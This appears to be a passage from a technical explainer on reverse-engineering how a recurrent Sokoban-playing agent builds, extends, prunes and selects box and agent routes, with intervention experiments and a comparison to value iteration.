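The box channel marks squares 3 and 4 because the box moves down from each of them. Shifting this pattern up one square gives squares 2 and 3, where the agent stands when it pushes the box. The agent's path also includes square 1.

The network still has to select the first of the agent's three moves, which it does mainly in the third layer, over the three ticks of a game step. On the first tick, one channel marks the agent's current square. The grid-next-action channels combine this mark with the planned agent movements, and planned movements in other directions lower each candidate's activation. Some of these channels' gates also subtract the box pattern from the agent pattern, which removes later pushes. By the second tick, the channel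 for the correct move is strongly active on the agent's square.

Pool-and-inject then spreads the largest value in that channel across the board. On the third tick, the corresponding pooled-next-action channel is active on every square. The final fully connected layers read the move from this channel, so they don't need to locate the agent.

Some channels have different functions on different ticks. The channel that marks the agent's square on the first tick is also the pooled channel for "left" on the third. A label based only on the last tick would miss the first function, so interpreting a channel's activations correctly requires knowing the tick.

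The agent sometimes pushes one box part of the way, turns to a second box, and then returns to the first, which can save walking. The path channels show where each box will go, but Taufeeque and colleagues can't yet explain how the network makes the important choice of when to switch between boxes.

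## How the Sokoban agent's weights extend a plan

The path channels show a plan once it exists. To find out how the network builds the plan, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) examined the weights that lead into those channels. They reported this work in *Interpreting learned search*, an earlier version of the paper on path channels.

The DRC(3,3) has too many weights to read one by one. Each layer receives 32 channels from the layer below and 32 from its own previous tick, and passes them to 32 channels through four gates. That makes 8,192 small kernels per layer and 24,576 across the three layers. The channel labels made the job manageable because the researchers could pick out, for example, the kernels that connect one box-right channel to another and consider how they would affect a route. They also ranked the inputs to each channel by the largest amount each one adds anywhere on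 the board.

The equations for a layer can also be simplified. When the researchers replaced the memory $c$ with its average at the start of every game step, performance fell by 21%, and doing the same to the gate $f$, which controls how much old memory stays, cost less than 3%. The same treatment of $i$, $j$, $o$ or the output $h$ left no level solved. For most purposes, then, a layer computes

$$h \approx o \odot \tanh(\mu + i \odot j)$$

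where $\mu$ is a constant. The plan still survives from one tick to the next, because the previous output enters every gate through the recurrent kernels. Those kernels do most of the work described below.

### Starting a route at boxes and targets

The encoder's two convolutions and the gate kernel that follows them have no nonlinear function between them, so they are equivalent to a single convolution with a 9×9 kernel. Taufeeque and colleagues multiplied out the weights to get this kernel for each gate and channel. The separate encoder layers are hard to interpret, but the combined kernel can be drawn as a colour picture of what it responds to, with green for the agent, brown for boxes and red for targets.

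In the first layer, the combined kernels for box-movement channels activate squares on one side of a box and the opposite side of a target. For a box-right channel, these are the squares to the right of a box, where a push to the right would take it, and the squares to the left of a target, from which a box could arrive by moving right. The agent's position has the same effect as a box's. One of the box-right channels responds only to the agent and boxes, so it doesn't start routes at targets.

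This is why Bush and colleagues saw decoded plans grow from both ends in their drawings. They inferred the process from the order in which arrows appeared, while the encoder kernels show directly that routes start from boxes and from targets.

A combined kernel reaches four squares in each direction, so it can mark a short route immediately. But it only sums its inputs before the gate applies its nonlinear function, so a box adds the same amount to a square three places away whether or not a wall stands between them. The encoder therefore produces rough candidate routes, which the recurrent kernels have to extend or remove.

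### Extending a route by one square

Taufeeque and colleagues call the main recurrent kernels linear plan-extension kernels. Each one continues a route by one square in the direction it already has. For a box-right channel, the forward kernel has most of its weight on the left-hand neighbour, so activity on one square spreads to the next square on the right. The backward kernel has its weight on the right-hand neighbour and spreads activity to the left. In simplified form, the input to the channel at square $s$ of a row is

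$$z(s) = w_f\,h(s-1) + w_b\,h(s+1) + u(s)$$

where $w_f$ and $w_b$ are the forward and backward weights and $u(s)$ stands for every other input, including the encoder's.

Take a row of eight squares with the agent on square 0, a box on square 1 and a target on square 7. A box-right channel should become active on squares 1 to 6, because the box has to be pushed from each of them. Suppose the encoder activates only the two ends of the route:

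| Times the kernels have run | Active squares |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1, 6 |
| 1 | 1, 2, 5, 6 |
| 2 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 |

The route would have needed five runs if it had started from the box alone. The real encoder saves even more time because its kernels reach several squares.

The formula also suggests why a completed route is stronger than an incomplete one. A square in the middle of a route gets input from both neighbours, while a square at a growing tip gets it from only one. When the forward and backward segments meet, the squares at their tips start getting input from a second neighbour, so their total input rises.

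A route can grow in several layers during one tick, but the dedicated channels are spread unevenly across the layers. Box-right has two in each of the three layers, while box-down has three in the first, three in the second and none in the third. A downward route presumably has to pass through the third layer in channels that mix several directions.

The agent-movement channels have linear kernels of their own, and the paths they extend stop at boxes and at the agent's own square.

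### Turning a corner

Most routes in Sokoban have corners. To extend a plan around a corner, a second kind of kernel, which the researchers call a turn plan-extension kernel, passes activity from one direction's channel to another's. If a box is due to arrive on a square by moving down, the kernel from box-down to box-right adds activity for a possible move right from that square. The same turn kernel extends routes both forward and backward.

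The turn kernels have smaller weights than the linear ones. At a square where a route could continue straight or turn, the straight continuation therefore starts with a higher activation and usually suppresses the turn. If the way ahead is blocked, the turn has less competition. *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*, the slides for a conference talk by Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, describes the result as routes that first run straight in each direction and then add turns near walls, or near squares that belong to a route in a perpendicular direction.

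The agent's preference for going straight ahead comes only from the relative size of two sets of weights, not from an explicit rule such as "try straight ahead first", so other inputs can outweigh it.

Taufeeque and colleagues regard the linear and turn kernels as a transition model, the part of a planner that predicts what each action does. The kernels encode that a box pushed right ends up one square further right and can then be pushed again, but they encode much less about the rest of the game. A textbook Sokoban planner would compute the new positions of the agent and all the boxes after each push, while this network mostly extends a separate route for each box. In the abstract of the published version, the researchers more cautiously describe the kernels as representing "part of a learned transition model".

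### Stopping at walls, boxes and targets

The extension kernels would extend the route indefinitely if nothing else stopped them. In the eight-square row, the forward kernel would extend it onto the target at square 7, where the box no longer needs to move, and the backward kernel would extend it to square 0, behind the box.

Other inputs cancel this spillover, as Taufeeque and colleagues show for a box-right channel in the second layer whose route is already complete. They separated the contributions to its gate $o$ and found that the extension kernels added activity beyond both ends of the route. The encoder and the first layer's target channels added negative amounts on the same squares, which stopped the extension. Walls block routes in the same way, through negative contributions from the encoder or from channels that represent fixed features of the board.

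The stopping signal is part of $u(s)$ in the formula above. If $w_f$ is 0.8 and square 6 has an activation of 1, the forward kernel adds 0.8 to the target's square, and a stopping signal of −0.8 brings the total to 0.

MVProp, one of the networks built for value iteration, blocks values at walls by multiplying them by a number close to 0. The Sokoban network instead subtracts a stopping signal, which works only if the signal is at least as large as the incoming activity. Subtraction can also take the total below 0, which multiplication by 0 cannot do.

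### Carrying a dead end back along the route

A kernel that copies positive activity to the next square also copies negative activity. In the simplified formula, a value of −1 on a wall square adds −0.8 to the neighbouring square if the weight is 0.8, and that neighbour then passes on whatever is left. The network uses this to abandon routes that lead nowhere. ("Negative" means opposite to the sign that marks a planned move, since some path channels use large negative values for their plans.)

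The network can erase a route that fails at either end because its kernels run in both directions. If a route grows forward from a box and hits a wall, the backward kernel carries the negative signal back towards the box. If a route grows backward from a target and hits a wall, the forward kernel carries the signal back towards the target.

Taufeeque and colleagues follow the second case on a 20×20 level. The board has three important squares, D1, D2 and D3:

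1. A route grows backward from the target, up the board, in the box-down channels. At D1 it can continue up or branch to the left, which would put the new squares in a box-right channel. The linear kernels are stronger than the turn kernels, so it continues up.
2. At D2 it meets a wall. The turn kernels pass it to a box-right channel, where it keeps growing until it meets another wall at D3.
3. The gate $o$ of the box-right channel is strongly negative on the wall squares at D3, and so is the channel's output. The forward kernels carry this negative activity from D3 back towards D2.
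4. The box-down activation at D1 weakens. The branch to the left, which it had been suppressing, becomes active.
5. The new branch grows until it meets the route coming forward from the box.

The collision at D3 is visible at step 5, tick 1, counting both from zero. The correct route is in place 12 ticks later, at step 9, tick 1.

The network seems to backtrack without the saved list of untried branches that a conventional search program returns to. The turn kernels run on every tick, so they keep producing a signal for the branch at D1 for as long as the route passes through that square. The plan can switch to that branch once the signal for the other direction is no longer stronger.

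The route also reached a wall at D2 but persisted there, probably because it turned onto open floor and the new part of the route kept sending positive activity to the squares near D2. At D3 no turn was possible, and there was no such activity to offset the negative signal.

This backtracking is gradual. The negative signal and the old route's positive activity combine on each square, and the result depends on which is larger. According to the published abstract, the network removes only "the last few steps" of a failed route, whereas according to the earlier version, the mechanism removes bad branches entirely. In the 20×20 level, the signal had to weaken the route all the way back to D1 before the alternative could appear.

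### Choosing one direction on each square

The extension kernels can leave several directions active on the same square. A box can only move in one of them next, so the network needs a mechanism to select one direction.

The agent chooses between directions using winner-takes-all weights between its short-term path channels. Taufeeque and colleagues averaged the kernel weights for each pair of directions and found positive weights from each direction to itself and negative weights between different directions. An active box-down channel therefore strengthens itself and weakens box-right, box-left and box-up on the same square. Over several ticks, this interaction and the sigmoid function in the gates come close to selecting the direction with the highest activation.

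A small example with made-up weights shows how a tie can break. The down and right channels both start at 0.50. In each round, down becomes 1.6 times its old value minus half of right's old value, and right becomes 1.5 times its old value minus half of down's old value. Results are clipped to between 0 and 1.

| Round | Down | Right |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.63 | 0.48 |
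| 3 | 0.77 | 0.40 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.21 |
| 5 | 1 | 0 |

The two directions differ only in the weight with which each one strengthens itself. If both weights were 1.6, the two channels would rise together and end at 1.

The long-term channels are outside this competition, so a later push in another direction can stay in the plan.

Winner-takes-all competition also helps explain why the network usually finds short routes. All its routes grow at about the same speed, so the two halves of a shorter route tend to meet first. According to Taufeeque and colleagues, the competition then stabilises that route because its activation is higher, and removes the other routes for the same box. The network can do this without counting the squares in each route and comparing the totals.

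### Two equally good routes, tick by tick

Taufeeque and colleagues built a level in which a box can reach its target in two equally good ways, down and then right or right and then down. In outline, with B for the box, T for the target and arrows for the pushes, it looks like this:

```
B > > v
v . . v
v . . v
> > > T
```

The box square belongs to both routes, so the network has to choose a direction there. The researchers added together the activations of two second-layer channels, one box-down and one box-right, and tracked the sum over time. Steps and ticks are again counted from zero.

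| Time | Ticks so far | State of the plan |
|---|---|---|
| Step 0, tick 1 | 2 | Both routes are visible, and down and right are about equally active on the box square |
| Step 1, tick 2 | 6 | Down has won on the box square |
| Step 2, tick 1 | 8 | The kernels have finished extending the plan |

Both routes appear so early because the encoder draws segments from the box and the target before the recurrent kernels have had much time to work. Between the second and eighth ticks, the linear kernels lengthen the segments and the turn kernels add the corners. Stopping signals keep the routes from running past the target or into obstacles.

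Down wins because the averaged weight with which it strengthens itself is larger than the one for right, as in the example with made-up numbers. This difference between the weights happened to arise in training and doesn't depend on the level. The preference does no harm because the two routes are equally good.

The choice on the box square came two ticks before the extension ended. The network therefore extended the plan and selected a route at the same time, rather than completing both routes and then comparing them.

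Taufeeque and colleagues attribute the losing route's disappearance to this competition, but it acts only between channels on the same square, and the two routes share few squares. The extension kernels presumably suppress the rest of the losing route. Once the rightward channel is inactive on the box square, the next square loses its support from that side, and any negative activity spreads along the route as it would from a wall.

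### Updating the plan after a push

A plan has to shrink as the agent carries it out. On the first tick after each move, the encoder receives the new positions. Its combined kernels for the path channels include filters that detect the agent or a box and often add activity opposite in sign to the plan's. When the agent pushes a box to the right, it steps onto the square the box has left, and the filter that detects the agent there cancels the box-right activity. This removes the first move from the plan without a separate record of past moves.

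This also triggers the transfer from long-term to short-term channels on a square where one box moves right and another later moves down. The long-term box-down channel adds activity to the short-term box-down channel's gate $o$ throughout, but the gate $j$ stays nearly closed while the short-term box-right channel is active. Once the first box is pushed, the new observation cancels the box-right activity, so $j$ opens and the short-term box-down channel can represent the later push without the network needing a clock. Another short-term box-down channel, in the first layer, also contributes to this channel.

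### When the weights take this form

Taufeeque and colleagues measured the weights in saved copies of the network and found that the winner-takes-all pattern had appeared by about 19 million steps, roughly 1% of the two-billion-step training run.

This fits the earlier findings on behaviour. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues found that the same network had developed most of its benefit from thinking steps by 70 million training steps, and Bush and colleagues' network began to benefit within its first 50 million. Mutual inhibition between directions therefore seems to be in place before the agent gets most of its benefit from extra thinking time, or at about the same stage.

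The order alone doesn't show that one causes the other. The measurement at 19 million steps covers only the winner-takes-all weights, so it doesn't show when the extension kernels and the stopping signals formed. At least a rough form of the path channels probably existed by then, because competition between directions would be of little use without some path activity to compete over.

### Four more training runs

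The next table counts the automatic channel labels in the original network and in the four that Taufeeque and colleagues trained from other random weights. It counts each path channel twice, once as box or agent and once as long-term or short-term. The last two columns give the number of channels that hold the next action on the agent's square and the number that hold it on the whole board.

| Network | Box | Agent | Long-term | Short-term | Next action, agent's square | Next action, whole board |
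|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 31 | 7 | 5 | 33 | 3 | 4 |
| New run 1 | 21 | 7 | 2 | 26 | 3 | 3 |
| New run 2 | 28 | 8 | 5 | 31 | 4 | 4 |
| New run 3 | 27 | 8 | 5 | 30 | 4 | 3 |
| New run 4 | 27 | 6 | 5 | 28 | 3 | 3 |

These counts are approximate. In the original network, the automatic method found 31 box channels, while the researchers had labelled 20 by hand, probably because the method also counts some channels that mix several directions.

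The averaged linear kernels look alike in all five networks. Their weights are high in the direction of extension and close to zero elsewhere, whether the plan grows forward or backward. The evidence for this half of the replication is stronger than the evidence for the other half.

The winner-takes-all pattern recurs less clearly. A caption in the paper says that different directions inhibit each other in all the networks, but the text says "most" of them show the pattern and describes the weights between directions as "negative or weaker". A weight that is positive but weaker than the others does not inhibit anything by itself. It could still help the strongest direction pull ahead, though the losing direction might then fade more slowly or stay partly active.

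The solution's reappearance shows only that it is stable for this network design and this game. The researchers note that a transformer, an ordinary deep convolutional network or an LSTM without convolutions might learn a different solution, as might a DRC trained on another game.

### Averages and individual kernels

The neat kernels in the paper are averages over many connections. The original network has three box-down channels in the first layer and three in the second. Each first-layer channel connects to each second-layer channel through four gates, which gives 36 separate kernels. Taufeeque and colleagues also show individual box-down kernels, and they report seeing the ideal pattern in many of them but not in most.

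An average can still describe the combined effect fairly well, because the contributions of different channels add up inside a single gate. If three channels held identical routes, they would act like a single kernel equal to the sum of their three kernels, however irregular each one was. Irregular weights that point in different directions would cancel, and the shared push along the route would remain.

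The channels represent routes differently, however. Some are long-term and others short-term, some use the opposite sign, and many hold their information one square away from where it belongs. The gates also multiply one another's results instead of adding them. The averaged kernels are therefore best read as describing the main tendency of the weights. An exact simulation of the network would also need the irregular kernels, whose irregularities may have functions that averaging hides.

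### Behaviour that the account doesn't explain

Taufeeque and colleagues describe their work as a partial reverse-engineering, with some large gaps. For example, the kernels explain how each box gets a route, but not what determines when the network switches between boxes.

The direction of growth is also only partly explained. Routes tend to grow towards boxes and targets, but only if the box and the target are no more than 10 to 15 squares apart. Kernels that extend every route and turn at every opportunity would instead spread activity over all the open floor, so the routes must be guided by some other signal, which the researchers haven't found.

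Routes also fade at about the same distance. On a 40×40 version of the level with D1, D2 and D3, the original network couldn't extend its plan beyond 10 to 15 squares, and it failed the level. We would expect this if each square passed on a little less activity than it received. For example, if 80% survived each move, 11% would be left after 10 squares and under 4% after 15. Most routes on the standard training boards are short enough that such losses don't matter.

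The role of the unlabelled channels is also unclear. The paper's channel table calls them "not very useful", but its main text says that their activations are sometimes important and that the network appears to use them on harder levels. The researchers are confident that these channels can affect the agent's moves only through the short-term path channels, which predict the next action almost perfectly. They call the unlabelled channels heuristics, meaning that the channels probably raise or lower the activation of particular routes for unknown reasons.

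Even some labelled channels have odd features. In one long-term channel, which also seems to hold alternative routes, the activation on the outer walls rises steadily during an episode, as if it tracked elapsed time. In another channel, a single square near the edge stays negative for the first half of the episode and then slowly increases. The researchers suggest, with a question mark, that it tracks either time or the expected reward.

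The network's choice of route can also depend on details that don't affect which route is best. Slightly changing an obstacle's shape, or moving the agent by one square, sometimes makes the network choose a different plan. Competition between nearly equal activations would make this possible, because a tiny initial difference can determine which one prevails. Such competition doesn't explain where the difference comes from or why a particular detail favours one route over another.

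## Altering channels and weights to test the account

The labels and kernels show how the Sokoban network could build a plan and turn it into moves. To test whether it works this way, researchers changed activations or weights and observed the effect on the plan or the agent's moves.

### Clearing the stored plan

If the path channels carry the plan from one move to the next, erasing their contents should make the agent perform worse. Taufeeque and colleagues tested this in 2025 by setting a channel's stored value to zero and letting the network recompute it from the previous observation alone. The channel then held only what the network could compute in one game step. Holding the channel at zero throughout would have been a cruder test because it would have given the network activations unlike any that occurred in training.

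| Channels cleared | Number | Drop in solve rate |
|---|---|---|
| All path channels | 59 | 57.6% |
| Random selection of path channels | 37 | 41.3% |
| All other channels | 37 | 10.5% |

Clearing a random selection of 37 path channels still caused a drop about four times as large as clearing 37 other channels. This control is important because the path channels outnumber the others, so clearing all of them might do more damage simply by removing more.

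The unaltered network solves 76.6% of these medium-difficulty levels. If the drops are relative to that rate, as the paper's table indicates, the network still solved about a third of the levels with every path channel cleared. It can presumably rebuild short routes from scratch within one game step.

The clearing test measures which channels store information over time, not which ones the network needs. Clearing the other channels causes only a small drop, but this group includes the channels that mark targets and those that hold the next move, and the network can recompute both at every step. According to the researchers' informal notes, disabling just one target channel changed what happened in 18 of 20 levels.

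### Rewriting the next move

A channel could store something useful without matching the label the researchers gave it. To check the labels, Taufeeque and colleagues took 10,000 moves from ordinary levels and edited the channels in ways that should change the agent's move if the labels were right. They counted an edit as successful if it could produce any of the alternative moves they tried. The table also includes scores for the linear probes from their 2024 paper.

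| What the researchers edited | Success |
|---|---|
| Pooled-next-action channels | 99.7% |
| Grid-next-action channels | 98.9% |
| Box and agent channels together | 88.1% |
| Box channels | 86.3% |
| Agent channels | 53.2% |
| Activations, using the box probe | 82.5% |
| Activations, using the agent probe | 20.7% |

The scores near 100% confirm that the next-action channels control the output, but they provide little evidence about planning, since these channels come just before the final layers. The 86.3% for box channels is more informative because a box channel is supposed to describe where a box will go, and editing it changed what the agent did.

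The agent channels score lower partly because the test included moves where the agent was pushing a box. The researchers explain that these channels matter only when the agent is walking without pushing one.

For boxes, editing channels worked only slightly better than using the probe. The scores' error ranges overlap, and the probe scores come from hard levels, while the channel scores apparently come from medium ones. For the agent's own movements, editing channels worked much better.

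### How the probe edits worked

In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues edited activations by making the smallest change that would raise a probe's score to a chosen level $\alpha$:

$$h' = h + \frac{p}{\lVert p \rVert^2}\,\max(0,\ \alpha - h \cdot p)$$

Here $h$ is the list of activations at a square and $p$ is the probe's list of weights for the desired direction. Suppose $h = (3, -1)$, $p = (3, 4)$ and the target score is $\alpha = 30$. The score starts at 9 − 4 = 5, so it has to rise by 25. Since $\lVert p \rVert^2$ is also 25, the formula adds $p$ once and gives $(6, 3)$, which scores 18 + 12 = 30. The researchers also set the scores for the other directions and for "never" to zero.

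The probe scores in the table above are best-case figures. At each of about 8,000 points in hard levels, the researchers tried all three alternative directions and counted a success if any of them worked. The average success rate over individual attempts was 49.3% for the box probe and 7.1% for the agent probe. This way of counting makes a large difference. If each direction worked independently 49.3% of the time, at least one of the three would work 87% of the time. The channel scores are counted the same way, so 86.3% is how often at least one alternative direction worked, not how often the researchers could impose a direction of their choice.

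The researchers counted this way because the agent often resisted edits that would have trapped a box, for instance by pushing it against a wall it would later have to leave to reach its target. In most cases the agent also returned to a better plan once the editing stopped. The researchers suggest that both effects arise because each edit changed only one square, leaving contradictory information on the rest of the board. When two plans were equally good, an edit could hold the agent to one of them.

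For the probe that predicts which box the agent will move next, edits worked in only 5.5% of attempts, or 15.1% in the best case.

### Steering the agent onto a longer route

Bush and colleagues tested whether the agent would follow an altered plan to the end, since changing one move doesn't show this. They used levels that offered a short route and a long one. In Agent-Shortcut levels, the agent can walk either way to the region that contains all the boxes and targets. In Box-Shortcut levels, three boxes stand next to targets, and the agent can push the fourth along either route. Without interference, the agent takes the short route.

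They made two changes, using the weights of their single-square probes:

- On every square of the short route, they added the probe's vector for "never" at every step.
- On the first square of the long route, they added the vector for the direction that leads along it. They stopped once the agent or the box had started on that route.

An attempt counted as successful only if the agent then solved the whole level by the long route. As a control, the researchers repeated everything with random vectors of similar size. The table gives the success rate, averaged over five trained probes or five random ones.

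| Layer edited | Agent-Shortcut, trained | Agent-Shortcut, random | Box-Shortcut, trained | Box-Shortcut, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6 | 33.7 | 56.2 | 31.5 |
| 2 | 90.1 | 29.8 | 72.7 | 30.9 |
| 3 | 98.8 | 27.8 | 80.6 | 4.1 |

The trained vectors did better in every case, most clearly for boxes in the third layer. But the random vectors worked surprisingly often, and their results varied widely. In the third layer, their Agent-Shortcut scores averaged 27.8% with a standard deviation of 37.9 points, so at least one of the five random vectors must have worked in more than two thirds of the levels. Any strong disturbance along the short route may be enough to send the agent the other way. The results are least convincing for boxes in the first layer, where the trained vectors beat the random ones by only 25 points.

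Bush and colleagues also varied the strength of the edits. Weak edits did little, while very strong ones pushed the activations too far from their usual range. Marking more squares of the long route helped when the edits were weak and did harm when they were strong.

When they left out the "never" marks, success fell much more in the Agent-Shortcut levels than in the Box-Shortcut ones. They suspect that the network plans the agent's walks mainly by avoiding certain squares and plans box routes differently. The winner-takes-all weights are one possible reason for the difference. If strengthening one direction on the box's square suppresses the others, a single arrow could be enough to redirect the box.

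### Replacing thinking time with an edit

A harder test is to make the agent solve levels it would otherwise fail. Bush and colleagues built 200 more corridor levels, in which the agent blocks the entrance if it immediately pushes the nearby box onto its target. The agent failed all 200 without thinking steps but solved the vast majority when given them.

The researchers gave the agent no thinking steps but added part of the correct plan to its activations. They marked that the agent would walk into a corridor, that a nearby box would move out of the way, or both. Some of these edits let the agent solve levels that it could otherwise solve only with thinking time.

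This is good evidence that thinking steps help by changing the plan. If they helped in some other way, such as by letting the activations settle, adding an arrow shouldn't have replaced them.

The effect of an edit also depended on the layer. In the second layer, marking the agent's path worked very well, but marking the box's route worked no better than a random vector. In the third layer, marking the box's route was much more effective than marking the agent's path. Bush and colleagues suggest that the network detects conflicts between plans in the second layer or between the second and the third, and that it revises box routes in the third. These results alone can't confirm that the layers have these separate roles, since an edit can also fail because later computation overwrites it.

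### Removing the competition between directions

These experiments all changed the contents of the plan, but Taufeeque and colleagues also altered parts of the process that builds it. One test used the level in which a box can reach its target equally well by going down and then right or right and then down. Normally, only the downward direction remains on the box's square, and the route that starts to the right disappears.

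The researchers set the kernels between the box-down and box-right channels to zero, and both routes then stayed active. The choice between routes therefore depends on connections between directions, as the winner-takes-all account predicts. The losing route does not simply fade with time, and the encoder and the kernels within each direction are not enough to remove it.

Kernels between directions also carry routes around corners, so removing them should weaken turning as well as competition. Weaker turning may not matter in this level, since each route has only one corner. The encoder starts one leg at the box and the other at the target, so the two legs can grow in straight lines until they meet. In a level with more corners, the same change might break the routes, which would make the result harder to interpret.

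### Reversing the signal from a wall

Taufeeque and colleagues tested whether negative signals from walls cause backtracking. They used the 20×20 level in which a route runs into a wall at the square D3, and replaced the negative activations on the wall squares near D3 with positive ones of the same size. The network no longer abandoned the route, and its final plan went through the wall.

They then made the same change in a much larger sample, from 512 levels. They looked for moments when a plan's activation fell by more than half in one step, after a neighbouring square in the path channel had become negative. Making the negative values positive prevented the backtracking in 85.1% of cases for long-term channels and 48.9% for short-term channels.

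The difference would make sense if short-term plans can disappear in more than one way. Only short-term channels take part in the winner-takes-all competition, so a rival direction could still suppress a route after the researchers reversed the signal from the wall. For long-term channels, the negative signal seems to be the main reason plans disappear in most of the cases they examined.

However, the researchers selected moments when a negative neighbour was already present, so the percentages don't show how often the network abandons a plan for this reason rather than another.

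Reversing the sign also both removes a negative signal and adds new support for the route. If a wall square has an activation of −1 and passes 80% of it to its neighbour, the neighbour receives −0.8 before the change and +0.8 after it. Each effect accounts for half of that 1.6 difference. Setting the wall squares to zero instead would show whether removing the negative signal is enough by itself.

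### Giving two routes a head start

If the network chooses short routes because their two ends meet sooner, the researchers should be able to make it choose a long route by making that route's ends meet early.

Taufeeque and colleagues built a level with two routes for a box, 13 and 7 squares long. They initialized the path channels with both routes, leaving two squares out of each, so both needed the same further growth. The agent took the longer route. When they left out three squares of the longer route and two of the shorter, the agent took the shorter one.

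One missing square reversed the network's choice of route, even though the lengths of the routes stayed the same. A network that counted the squares in each finished route would have chosen the shorter one both times. The result fits a race in which the first route to connect gains an advantage, and it suggests that the strength of a route doesn't measure its length.

With equal head starts, the race should end in a tie, so the account doesn't explain why the longer route won. The level may have favoured the direction in which that route began, just as the downward direction won when two routes were equally good. Repeating the test on a mirror image of the level would help separate the effect of direction from that of length.

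### Strengthening the weights on large boards

The account also suggests a way to improve the network without retraining it. If plans fade on large boards because each square passes on too little activity, strengthening the recurrent weights should help the plans spread further.

When Taufeeque and colleagues multiplied the network's recurrent weights by 1.2, it solved zigzag levels up to 25×25, instead of only up to 15×15.

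They also tried the stronger weights on the 40×40 version of the backtracking level, which the original network had failed. The plan extended much further, and the agent was halfway to solving the level by step 100 and later solved it.

The factor used for that level is less clear. In the latest version of the paper, the main text gives 1.4, but the appendix gives 1.2 and shows the network getting stuck at 1.4. The factor of 1.2 seems more likely, since it also worked on the zigzag levels.

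A simplified calculation shows why 1.4 could be too much. Suppose again that 80% of the activity normally survives each move:

| Weights multiplied by | Share passed on per square | Activity left after 15 squares |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 4% |
| 1.2 | 0.96 | 54% |
| 1.4 | 1.12 | 547% |

In the real network, the gates would stop the activity from growing that far. But wrong routes would also grow instead of fading, and the stopping signals might no longer be strong enough to suppress them.

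The zigzag result answers a question left open by the thinking-step experiments, since more time couldn't help on these boards if the plan faded before its two ends met. It also shows that the simpler read-out used for large boards can't have been the only obstacle, because stronger recurrent weights turned failures into successes. That read-out could have caused some failures, as it has only 135 weights and chose the same move as the original final layers 77.9% of the time.

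The experiment doesn't isolate the plan-extension kernels. For the zigzag levels, the researchers name the full sets of kernels that process input from the layer below and the layer's own previous output. These sets also include the connections through which directions compete and through which the target channels stop a route. Scaling only the kernels that extend a route would be a more direct test.

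### Single levels and large samples

The experiments differ greatly in how many levels they cover:

| Experiment | Sample |
|---|---|
| Editing channels | 10,000 moves from standard levels |
| Editing through probes | About 8,000 points in hard levels |
| Clearing channels | Standard levels of medium difficulty |
| Reversing the signal from a wall | One built level, then cases from 512 levels |
| Steering onto a long route | 200 built levels of each type |
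| Removing competition | One built level |
| Two routes with a head start | One built level |
| Strengthening weights | Zigzag levels of increasing size and one 40×40 level |

Every set of 200 levels in Bush and colleagues' experiments contains only 25 designs, each in eight versions made by rotating and reflecting the board. The reported standard deviations measure variation between probes, not between levels, so they don't show how well the results would carry over to new designs.

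The evidence that the path channels hold a plan and influence the agent's moves therefore comes mostly from large samples of ordinary levels, while the evidence about how the network chooses between routes comes from single levels the researchers built to make the choice easy to see. Only the backtracking test covers both.

A single level can refute the claim that the network always picks the shorter of two routes. It can't show how often competition between directions settles the choice on ordinary boards, where four boxes, many walls and the agent's own path all affect the plan. Measuring that would require removing the same kernels while the network plays thousands of standard levels, and counting how often conflicting routes remain.

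The kernel experiments also used just one trained network. The comparison with four other training runs covered channel labels and weight patterns, so the same changes would probably have the same effects in those networks. The link between plans and moves has broader support, because Bush and colleagues found it in a network they trained separately.

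## Plan extension compared with the Bellman backup

The Sokoban network's extension kernels and the Bellman backup both update a square from its neighbours and can carry information about a distant target across the board one square at a time. They differ in which quantities they store, how they combine those quantities and how they choose between routes.

Because the Sokoban network has separate channels for different directions, it is easiest to compare with a form of value iteration that also keeps directions apart. This form uses action values. An action value $Q(s,a)$ measures how good it is to take action $a$ on square $s$ and then continue as well as possible. Its backup is

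$$Q_{k+1}(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma \max_{a'} Q_k(s',a')$$

where $s'$ is the square that $a$ leads to, and $a'$ runs over the moves available there. The highest action value on a square is the square's ordinary value. In the value iteration network of Tamar and colleagues, each action has its own channel for these numbers.

| | Value iteration | Plan extension |
|---|---|---|
| Stored on each square | One value, or one per action | A positive or negative activation per direction, with separate channels for the near and distant future |
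| Start of spreading | Moves that earn a reward, here the move into the goal | Targets, boxes and the agent |
| Combining neighbours | Only the best next move counts | Weighted inputs add up, and gates limit the result |
| Effect of walls | They rule out moves | They add negative activity, which can spread along a route |
| Choice of direction | The highest action value wins | Directions on a square suppress one another while the plan is still growing |
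| Effect of length | Each move costs a fixed factor or amount | The shorter route usually connects first |
| Settling | Certain, if the discount is below 1 | Common, but not guaranteed |

The last row follows largely from the difference between adding inputs and taking their maximum. Suppose every square in a long line has the value 1 and passes 80% of it to each neighbour. If each square keeps only its largest input, the values become 0.8, then 0.64, and shrink toward zero. If each square adds the inputs from both sides, the values become 1.6, then 2.56, and keep growing until something limits them.

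In the Sokoban network, the gates keep activity from growing without limit, but it can still fail to settle. When Taufeeque and colleagues multiplied the recurrent weights by 1.4 on a 40×40 board, the plan got stuck in a wrong loop, and activations on other squares changed apparently at random on every step.

### Running a kernel on the small maze

The ten-square maze shows how the numbers differ. Put a box on S and make G its target:

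```
S a b x y
# # c # z
G e d # #
```

An idealised kernel, with made-up weights, can send out two signals:

- **From the target.** The move onto the target, left from e, has an activation of 1. Every other move gets 0.9 times the activation of the next move if the route continues straight, or 0.6 times if it turns.
- **From the box.** The box's only possible move, right from S, has an activation of 1. It passes on 0.9 times its activation to a move straight ahead and 0.6 times to a turn.

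Moves into walls stay at 0, and a route can't reverse direction. The example leaves out negative signals and competition between directions. It also keeps the two signals apart until the end, whereas in the real network they share channels and can reinforce each other.

The target's signal starts in round 1, when moving left from e gets a signal of 1. Moving left from d gets 0.9 in round 2. Moving down from c leads to d, where the route turns, so it gets 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54 in round 3. The signal reaches S in round 6, the same round as the front in value iteration. The table lists the final numbers alongside the action values for a discount of 0.9.

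| Move | Action value | Signal from target | Signal from box | Sum of signals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S, right | 0.59 | 0.26 | 1 | 1.26 |
| a, right | 0.66 | 0.29 | 0.90 | 1.19 |
| b, down | 0.73 | 0.49 | 0.54 | 1.03 |
| c, down | 0.81 | 0.54 | 0.49 | 1.03 |
| d, left | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.29 | 1.19 |
| e, left | 1 | 1 | 0.26 | 1.26 |
| b, right | 0.59 | 0 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
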